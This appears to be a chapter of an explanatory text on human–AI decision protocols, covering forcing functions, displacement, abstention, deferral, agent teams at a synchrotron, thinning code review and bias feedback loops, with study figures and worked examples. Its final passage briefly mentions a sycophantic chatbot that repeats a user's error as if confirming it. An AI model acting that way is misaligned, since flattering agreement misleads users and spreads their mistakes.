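Any exchange between a person and an AI, whether of labels or arguments, needs an interaction protocol that sets who judges first, what each party sees and who settles a disagreement. A hospital can change this protocol without retraining its doctors or its software, and it can test one version against another. The table shows how the main types of protocol apply to the earlier example of a radiologist who sees nothing wrong in a knee scan that a classifier labels abnormal.

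| Protocol | What happens to the scan | Error it helps prevent | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | She sees the scan and the label "abnormal" together, then decides | Overlooking an injury that the AI found | Accepting a false alarm without a full look of her own |
| Judgment first, then advice | She records "normal", sees the label and decides again | Adopting the AI's answer before forming a view | Defending a first judgment that is wrong |
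| Independent judgments and a rule | She records "normal" and never sees the label; a formula or a colleague settles the disagreement | One party swaying the other | Losing what she could have explained or found on a second look |
| Evidence without a recommendation | She asks about a torn ligament and sees the signs for and against it | Copying a ready-made answer | Reading the evidence to suit the view she already has |
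| Abstention or deferral | The AI is unsure and gives no label, so she decides alone | Following the AI's weakest advice | Having no second opinion on a difficult scan |

Each protocol makes one kind of error less likely and another more likely. The choice therefore depends on which errors a hospital's doctors tend to make and which do more harm.

### Advice first or judgment first

A person who sees the AI's answer first may never form a view of her own, which leaves her open to automation bias. Asking for her judgment first avoids this and leaves a record of who corrected whom. But it gives her a position to defend, and people already tend to give advice too little weight.

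In the ECG experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, readers who judged first did much worse than those who saw the AI's answer with the trace. Those who saw the answer at once were also more accurate than the AI, so they can't simply have copied it. They may have used the suggested diagnosis to work out what to look for. That would help most when readers often get it wrong alone, and in this experiment they were right little more than half the time without the AI.

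The knee experiment is less clear, because the two papers that report it disagree about how accurate the radiologists were when they judged first.

### Deliberate friction

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's answer makes it harder for them to accept that answer without thinking. Researchers call designs with this purpose cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they commit to a decision.

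In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to either make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. These three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

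| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the AI chose wrong, forcing made people less likely to follow it, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that on the rest, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice too. That may be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion is dangerous and ignoring a right one is not.

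Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, although the difference in liking could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure decision time, but a 30-second wait adds six minutes to a dozen decisions, which would matter in a busy clinic.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental load, and combining the two questions may have been counterproductive. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful,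 so a company that chose between the two by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

Leaving out part of an AI's explanation can also create friction. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

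All of these designs are meant to make people less ready to accept the AI's answer. The doctors in the knee and ECG studies already rejected too much correct advice, so a design that only made them more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy.

### Displaced collaboration

Another way to stop the AI from swaying people is to withhold its answer. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza and colleagues compare five protocols, including foreclosure, in which doctors work without AI, and replacement, in which the AI decides alone. In traditional support, doctors see the AI's advice with the case. In inhibition, they must judge the case before they see the advice.

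Under displacement, one doctor judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees with her, her judgment is final. If it disagrees, a second doctor judges the case without knowing either answer, and the second doctor's judgment is final.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 radiologists | 44 medical professionals | 16 orthopaedists | 256 specialists and trainees |
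| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | Up to 90 |
| Doctors alone (foreclosure) | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone (replacement) | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI advice first (traditional) | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Judgment first (inhibition) | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

No protocol was best in every study. Displacement did best in three, although its lead over judgment first on the X-rays was not significant. On the ECGs, showing the advice first did best, and displacement did worse than the AI alone. The paper gives the endoscopy AI's accuracy as 80, 82 and 84 percent in different places, so displacement may have beaten that AI by as little as one percentage point.

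Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by drawing first judgments at random from their records, so none of the doctors worked under it. A real second doctor might judge differently if she knew she was seeing only disputed cases.

Displacement gives each disagreement to someone with no position to defend. The earlier formula for judging first still applies if the second doctor's accuracy replaces R, the share of disagreements that the pair settles correctly. The knee radiologists settled only about half of their own disagreements with the AI correctly, but a fresh radiologist is right about 76 percent of the time. Using 76 percent in the formula gives a predicted accuracy of 87 percent, the same as in the simulation. A second ECG reader was right only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

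The extra doctor also contributes much of the gain. Three radiologists judging independently and deciding by majority would reach about 85 percent without any AI. That would take about 2.4 readings per case, even if the third read only the scans on which the first two disagreed. Displacement takes about 1.3, because the radiologists and the AI agreed on 68 percent of the scans. The AI therefore mainly saves doctors' time in this comparison.

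These results are awkward for an interactionist account. Accuracy changed with the protocol, as the account predicts, but in three of the four studies doctor and AI never communicated under the most accurate protocol. Under that protocol, the first doctor doesn't learn that anyone disagreed, and nobody can discuss the case and reach an answer that none of them had at the start. A statistical rule could replace the second doctor, as in the experiment with noisy photographs, but it would have the same drawbacks and would need past cases with known answers.

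Cabitza and colleagues offer a chart to help hospitals choose a protocol. It predicts each protocol's accuracy from the doctors' accuracy, the AI's accuracy and a measure of how appropriately doctors rely on advice. The chart correctly identified the best protocol in all four studies and predicted its accuracy to within five points. Its predictions for judgment first are much less accurate. The published formula and figures give 70 percent for the knee scans, where doctors scored 77, 78 percent for the ECGs, where they scored 66, and 77 percent for the X-rays, where they scored 88. A hospital would do better to test the protocols it is considering on its own cases.

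### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person considers several possible answers and the AI supplies evidence for and against each without choosing one. Most decision-support systems instead recommend an answer and then give reasons for it.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for images of skin lesions. It uses the weight of evidence, which in its standard form is the logarithm of the ratio between how common a feature is when a diagnosis is true and how common it is when the diagnosis is false. Suppose a feature appears in 60 percent of melanomas and 15 percent of other lesions. The ratio is four, so finding the feature has a weight of about 1.4 in favour of melanoma. Not finding it has a weight of about 0.75 against melanoma, because the feature is missing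 from 40 percent of melanomas and 85 percent of other lesions.

Weighing such evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer the easier option, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high enough and there is time to explore. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the design in an experiment and found that it did not improve decisions and that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence on each side.

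Evaluative AI also has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than the person: withholding its overall judgment deprives the person of valuable information and makes it harder for the AI to correct their mistakes. The radiologist who thinks the knee is normal may look mainly at the evidence that supports her view, or never ask about the actual injury. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best in some applications, such as making decisions at scale.

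Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, also want people to do more of the reasoning themselves. Someone given a finished answer has to work backwards to judge whether it makes sense, and people who only supervise a usually reliable system are poor at noticing its errors. Zhang and colleagues judge a design by how easily users can detect and correct the AI's errors, and by how little harm an unnoticed error does.

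One of their examples is a tool that marks regions of very large medical images that physicians should check for cancer, without making a diagnosis. Its developers tuned it to avoid missing suspicious regions, because a region marked by mistake takes the physician only a little time to check. Physicians who check only the marked regions could still overlook a tumour that the tool failed to mark.

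### When the AI gives no advice

An AI can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. The AI in the earlier example is right in 73 of the 80 cases where it is confident and 12 of the 20 where it is unsure, or 85 of 100 overall. If it gives advice only when it is confident, its advice is right 91 percent of the time.

Abstaining may also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group always got advice, while the other twice saw only the message "No advice available". Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and it always differed from their initial choice.

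Among the 30 percent who rated their own financial skills highest, 53 percent accepted this advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38 percent if it had always advised. Among the others, acceptance was 68 percent with abstention and 73 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own view and that abstention gives them some relief.

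Other explanations are possible. In cases where the AI gave one group no advice, it told the other group to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. This needless advice may have put confident people off following the AI. The researchers also told the abstention group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, although they had chosen the silent cases at random. Accepting the final advice didn't always improve a decision, because many people had already picked a good option. However, exploratory results suggest that abstention made the confident group more accurate.

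An AI's silence can also mislead people. A radiologist who gets no label may assume that the AI found nothing wrong. When the AI abstains, it should therefore make clear that it is unsure about the scan, so that she knows to look more carefully.

### Learning to defer

An AI usually abstains when it is unsure, but the cases it is unsure about may be hard for people too. Suppose an AI that would get 85 of 100 cases right alone passes 20 of them to a doctor and decides the other 80. If she gets 16 of the 20 right, together they get 89 of the 100 right. If she gets only 11 right, they get 84, one fewer than the AI would alone.

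Learning to defer addresses this problem. Developers train a model on cases that include both experts' past decisions and the correct answers. The model learns to predict the answer and to estimate whether the expert would do better. In medicine, for example, it might keep a case that is hard for it because doctors usually get such cases wrong, and pass an easier one to a doctor because doctors almost always get those right.

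An interactionist would object that delegation ends mutual correction on every delegated case. In the example, the AI gets 7 of its 80 cases wrong. A doctor who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would have gotten five or six of those right, but nobody asks her. The AI would also have been right on some of the cases she gets wrong.

This objection shows only that delegation gives up possible corrections. The same doctor would also disagree with about 15 of the AI's 73 correct answers. If she reviewed all 80 cases, she would improve the results only if she was right more than half the time when she overruled the AI. The radiologists in the knee study were not, so letting the AI keep those cases would not have reduced their accuracy. Delegation does more harm where people settle disagreements well, but a clinic that has only one party judge each case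 will have no record of how well its staff settle them.

A compromise is to let the AI answer every case and have a person check selected answers. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, ask which answers to send to an "editor", either an expert or a stronger AI. Sending too many wastes the editor's time on answers that need no change, while sending too few leaves errors uncorrected. They prove that the best rule sends an answer when

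probability that the editor would change it > α + β × cost of checking it

Here α sets how selective the rule is, and β rises when the editor's time is scarce. If α is 20 percent and β is 1 percent per minute, a two-minute check requires a 22 percent chance of a change, and a half-hour check requires 50 percent.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, so Mirrokni and colleagues have the system learn them from the editor's responses. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, their method balanced cost, needless checks and missed errors better than a language model asked to choose the answers.

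The system learns only from answers that someone checked, so it gets no data on errors in the answers it let through. A clinic could estimate how common these errors are by checking a random sample of the unchecked answers. The method also counts the editor's answer as correct, but human reviewers sometimes change answers that were right.

### Two limits on a longer exchange

Most of these protocols allow at most one round of advice. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, designed a method for conversations in which both parties can revise their views. It sets one limit on harm to correct human judgments and another on failures to supply what the person missed. For a doctor making a diagnosis, it works as follows:

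1. The doctor lists the diagnoses she considers possible and can add a message.
2. The AI estimates the probability of every diagnosis, then returns its own list with a reply.
3. The doctor revises her list and continues the conversation or stops.
4. When the true diagnosis becomes known, the software checks for both kinds of error and adjusts its settings for the next patient.

Counterfactual harm occurs if the doctor's list contains the true diagnosis in some round but the AI's reply leaves it out. A complementarity error occurs if the true diagnosis is missing from both lists in the final round. Complementarity here means supplying an answer the person lacks, which is narrower than synergy. Users can change these definitions, for example by counting harm only if the doctor has listed the diagnosis twice in a row.

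The software enforces the limits through two thresholds, τ for diagnoses on the doctor's list and λ for all others. The AI includes a diagnosis if one minus its probability is no greater than the relevant threshold. With τ at 0.90, for example, it keeps any diagnosis from her list that it considers at least 10 percent likely. After each patient, the harm threshold changes to

τ + η × (E − ε)

but never falls below zero. E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, ε is the limit on harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and η is 0.1. One harmful omission raises τ from 0.90 to 0.995, so the AI will then keep anything on her list that is at least 0.5 percent likely. Each patient without harm lowers τ by 0.005. It takes 19 of them to cancel one harmful omission, which holds the long-run rate at or below one in 20. The other threshold works in the same way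 with its own limit.

Noorani and colleagues prove that after T patients the average rate of harm is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT). In the example, this limit is 16 percent after 100 patients and about 6 percent after 1,000. The proof assumes nothing about how the doctor behaves, how accurate the AI is or whether the mix of patients changes.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. The limit is a share of all patients, so if the doctor lists the true diagnosis for only half of them, a 5 percent limit allows the AI to omit it for one in ten of those patients. An AI that listed every disease would satisfy both limits without helping anyone. The guarantee also covers only the AI's list, so the doctor may still drop a correct diagnosis that the AI kept or ignore one that it added.

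Noorani and colleagues therefore tested whether the limits affect people's answers. Fifty participants each did 20 rounds of a counting task. In each round, they saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many of one shape, such as triangles, it contained. They gave their guess as a range of three numbers. An AI that had analysed a noisy copy of the image gave its own list. Participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received a second list from the AI and gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI.

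| Version | Limit on harm | Limit on complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

People who used version A abandoned correct answers less often than those who used B, which had a looser limit on harm. They also recovered more initially missed answers than those who used C, which had a looser limit on complementarity errors. The limits therefore moved people's final answers in the intended direction, although each version had only about 17 users. A simulation of medical diagnosis, in which language models played both doctor and AI, showed the same pattern.

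With version A, people dropped a correct answer 5 percent of the time when the AI's list included it and 35 percent of the time when the list omitted it. Part of this difference may come from the images, since the AI probably omitted the right number more often in images that were hard to count. With version B, people who had missed the right number adopted it only 36 percent of the time even when the AI listed it, and 6 percent of the time when it did not.

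Using the method in a clinic would be harder because the software needs the true answer after every case. The counting task supplied it immediately, but a diagnosis may take months to confirm, and some patients never return. The thresholds would adjust slowly, and only to the patients whose outcomes the clinic learned.

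## Correction in long tasks and over repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far end with one answer to one question. People now also give tasks that take hours or weeks to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An early mistake can spoil the later steps, but somebody may repair it before the task ends. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task without an error only 67 percent of the time. If a colleague catches and repairs 70 percent of its errors before the next step, it will finish with no unrepaired errors 89 percent of the time.

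People and AI systems also change as they work together over a long time. People can adopt an AI's mistakes or lose skills they no longer practise, and developers keep replacing the model. These changes affect how well each can correct the other.

### One scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) traces how one scientist and a team of AI agents corrected each other. They mapped thin films of nanoparticles at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. A statistical model used the results so far to choose each new measuring position. The scientist gave instructions in ordinary language to a lead agent, which divided the work among four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one ran the statistical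 model and one drew live charts.

The software kept every message. A language model later searched the record for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It linked each correction to the message that introduced the error and the one that reported the fix, and a link counted only if two of three separate checks confirmed it. It found 392 corrections. The table combines the three sessions and leaves out 36 corrections for which no message had introduced the error.

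| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught by the same party | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a different specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | | 14 | 5 |

Depending on the session, 59 to 68 percent of corrections involved two or more participants. One participant introduced the error, caught it and later reported the fix in only 7 to 13 percent. That range understates self-correction because it leaves out cases where the fix came in the same message or where only a belief had to change. Participants caught their own errors in 25 to 39 percent of corrections.

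The scientist caught 12 percent of the specialists' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26 percent in the third. Over the same three sessions, the scientist caught 23, 5 and 17 percent of the lead agent's errors. The rise to 26 percent could be due to chance, since the scientist caught 15 of 57 errors in that session and 8 of 64 in the one before. Overall, the scientist caught about one in six of the agents' traced errors while writing less than 1 percent of the text. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 traced errors.

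The scientist and the agents tended to catch different kinds of error. In the third session, the program was supposed to allow measurements 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a chart that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent running the statistical model found and corrected the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two crystal structures, and that the analysis had fitted curves to peaks that weren't there. The agents caught slips they could check against files or data. The scientist had named the wrong data folder, given a value off by a factor of ten, and said that no data existed when the files were already on disk.

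The scientist caught errors by judging whether a picture made physical sense, while the agents caught them by comparing statements with code, logs or a calibration sample. The scientist made only one repair in the three sessions, so nearly every error the scientist caught needed an agent to fix it.

In long tasks, participants can also make errors because they forget. In the second session, the lead agent could hold less text at once, and the software condensed its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists caught 59 percent of the lead agent's errors in that session, compared with 30 and 25 percent in the others, and many of these were false statements about the specialists' own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller memory may explain the difference. If so, it helped that each specialist kept track of its own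 part of the work.

This small study can show how a team corrects errors but not how well, because errors that nobody noticed are missing from the record. If the agents made another 335 errors that everyone overlooked, the scientist caught one in twelve agent errors rather than one in six. The study covers one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform, and it doesn't compare the team with the scientist or the agents working alone, so it cannot show human augmentation or synergy. The main pattern does seem to hold when other models judge the corrections. Two models from another developer confirmed 84 and 79 percent of the traced corrections, and among those that both confirmed, 58 to 70 percent involved several participants. Planting known errors would be the simplest way to find out how many the team misses.

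### When output outgrows checking time

One scientist could follow five agents partly because they shared a single instrument, which took one measurement at a time. Writing software has no such limit. Suppose a reviewer can carefully check 40 code changes a week and catches 70 percent of the errors in them. If developers submit 100 changes and 10 contain errors, her 40 will include about four of those 10. She will catch 2.8 on average, so 7.2 get through. If AI doubles the output at the same error rate, she still catches 2.8, and 17.2 get through. To keep the number at 7.2, either the error rate would have to fall from 10 to about 4 percent, or she would have to choose her 40 changes well enough to include about 18 of the 20 with errors.

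*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 code changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double each engineer's output of code changes.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
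| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. But reviewers had to handle all the changes, whatever the cause. The company's total output rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

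The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have had a nearly fixed amount of close attention to give, as in the example. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes without any human comment roughly quadrupled. It is unlikely that so many more changes suddenly needed no comment, though some reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing wrong.

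Human review clearly became thinner, but it is less clear whether the code became worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to approve them.

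These are all weak measures of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and fewer people were looking for faults. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

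Data from other companies are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for changes that did show signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group that reviewed the least, the review rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

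Companies mostly respond by letting AI do more of the reviewing. This helps only as far as the reviewing model catches what the writing model missed, and models share many errors. It also gives people AI comments to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review code, 89 percent said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Only 25 percent used AI to decide which parts of a change to focus on. Using AI this way would let the reviewer in the example catch more errors without working longer.

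### Picking up an AI's bias

People also learn from the AI they work with, whether it is right or wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

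Another 50 people then worked with this classifier. On each of 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets more sad. Among their first answers on each set, that share rose to 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the classifier and 61.4 percent in the last. They had not yet seen the classifier's answer for that set, so they were not simply copying it.

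People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. Glickman and Sharot then switched the labels. The figure in the last block was 55.3 percent when they presented the classifier's answers as a person's, and 54.6 percent when they presented people's answers as an AI's. The bias therefore spread both because the classifier was more biased than people and because people gave more weight to answers labeled as an AI's.

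In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and a biased algorithm gave answers about 25 points too high. 120 people did 30 trials each with this algorithm, an accurate one and an erratic one. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, but the biased one had increased their bias by as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. In a longer version, 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm took on about 5 points of bias, a fifth of the algorithm's own.

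These two experiments measured the bias while people were still working with the AI, so they don't show whether it lasts. In a third experiment, one hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men, and everyone chose again. The pictures made people's choices more biased, so the effect outlasted the pictures at least briefly. None of these experiments shows that it persists for weeks.

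Asking for a person's judgment first is meant to keep it independent, but the result weakens this important safeguard because her judgment can already reflect what she learned from the AI on earlier cases. In the running example, the person is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 85, with independent errors. Suppose she learns to give the AI's answer in about a third of the cases where they used to disagree.

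| Per 100 cases | At first | After learning from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 80 | 82 |
| AI's errors that the person could catch | 12 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 97% | 93% |

A test of her skill would show that she has become slightly more accurate. But she can now catch only 8 of the AI's 15 errors, because she makes more of the same errors herself than she did before.

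### Losing skill

People may also do worse when the AI is absent. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

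The study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences in the patients, the season or a trend that had already begun could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

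| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but this disappears when the analysis adjusts for differences between endoscopists. That is probably because three who had found polyps less often than the group average did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The group was also gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

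The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After endoscopists in Poland began using AI, their odds of finding an adenoma without it were 31 percent lower (interval 11 to 47 percent). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp ranged from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. Both results would fit a modest loss, such as a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 24 percent. The settings also differed. The Polish endoscopists still had AI for other patients and may have looked less closely when it was off, while the Norwegians knew they no longer had it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a sign that endoscopists learn from AI over the long term. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but so far only one study has found it.

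A general loss of skill may harm mutual correction less than absorbing the AI's errors does. If the person in the running example falls from 80 to 74 percent accuracy and her errors stay independent, she can still catch 11 of the AI's 15 errors. Her loss of skill is more dangerous when the AI fails or is unavailable and she has to work alone.

### When the model changes

People who use an AI for a long time may learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make this knowledge useless. Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the team less accurate, if the new model makes mistakes where users have learned to trust the old one.

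Suppose a classifier reads 100 scans, 20 of them blurred. It is wrong on 12 of the blurred scans and 3 of the sharp ones, so it gets 85 right. A radiologist who knows this reads the blurred scans herself, getting 16 right, and accepts the classifier's answers on the sharp ones. Together they get 93 right. The developer then releases a version that is wrong on only 2 blurred scans but on 8 sharp ones. The classifier now gets 90 right, but if the radiologist carries on as before, the pair gets only 88.

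Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Developers can then train the new model with an extra penalty for new errors, though this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. In the example, avoiding new errors on sharp scans would be worth giving up some of the improvement on blurred ones, at least until the radiologist has learned the new pattern.

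Their experiments used classifiers from before chatbots were common, but the problem has probably become more common since. During He and colleagues' study, developers at the company got access to three new frontier models between September 2025 and February 2026. Someone who needs several months to learn a model's weaknesses may not finish before the next one arrives. A much better model can still be worth the disruption, because it makes fewer errors for people to catch.

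### Learning from corrections

Feedback can teach people to correct an AI better, but the evidence is limited. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests only weakly that feedback raises synergy, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study still followed an assistant after learning that it was often wrong. In the dots experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became better at the task, with their average error falling from 15.0 to 13.5 points, but they did not learn to tell when an algorithm is wrong.

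The weak results may be partly due to people seeing too few errors to learn from. In a typical experiment of about 30 cases, an AI that is right 85 percent of the time makes four or five mistakes, and one that is right 97 percent of the time makes about one. To see 20 mistakes by the second AI, a doctor would need almost 700 cases with known answers. A hospital could instead collect the AI's past errors and train doctors on them. It would have to include many correct answers and state the real error rate, or the doctors might learn to distrust the AI in general and reject good advice.

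Systems can learn from people's corrections too. In the simplest case, a correction changes the program itself. Once the agent had repaired the faulty grid in the X-ray experiment, the scientist didn't have to catch the fault again. Mirrokni and colleagues' system learns from an editor's changes which answers to send for checking. Developers can also retrain a model on users' corrections, but the result depends heavily on whether those corrections are right. If a hospital had retrained its classifier on every case in which the knee radiologists overruled it, 202 of the new labels would have been right and 238 wrong.

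Glickman and Sharot's classifier shows what happens to people's errors when a model is retrained on their answers. They trained it on four versions of the answers to the face task. Bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeded the true share of 50 percent.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of the answers | Bias in the answers | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's bias |
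|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's own | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, slightly more often "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same small bias stayed small when the classifier learned from accurate answers and grew when it learned from noisy ones. When answers are almost random, the pictures barely help the classifier predict them, so it does best by always giving the more common answer. Trained on the random answers, it labelled every picture "more sad". Trained on people's own answers, it became slightly more accurate than they were because their random mistakes partly cancelled out, but their shared bias remained. Corrections from many careful users can therefore improve a model, while hurried corrections can strengthen any bias the users share.

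### When the loop corrects errors and when it spreads them

A simple calculation shows when such a bias grows. Let b be people's bias and suppose a model trained on their answers has a bias of k × b. People who use the model move a share s of the way from their own bias to the model's. Feedback about the right answers also removes a share c of the bias they started with. After one round, their bias is

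b × [1 + s(k − 1) − c]

The bias shrinks only if c is greater than s(k − 1). In the face experiment, k was about 5, and in the longer dots experiment, s was about 0.2. With these values and no feedback, a bias of 3 points would grow to 5.4 after one round and 9.7 after two. Feedback would have to remove more than 80 percent of the bias in each round to shrink it. If people's answers were accurate enough to bring k down to 1, any useful feedback would reduce the bias.

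The two values come from different tasks, so they are only illustrative. Glickman and Sharot also ran the loop only once, from people to a classifier to new people, so their claim that small errors snowball is an extrapolation. It is plausible where developers train new models on text or decisions that older models have influenced.

Feedback helps most when it comes from outside the exchange. The X-ray team had calibration samples and files that neither side could dispute. In the face and dots experiments, people saw only the AI's answer, so they learned its mistakes along with what it got right. A sycophantic chatbot is worse in this respect, because it may repeat the user's own error as if confirming it. Outside evidence can also be one-sided. A laboratory can tell an endoscopist that a polyp she removed was harmless, but she gets no such feedback on an adenoma that both she and the AI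 missed.

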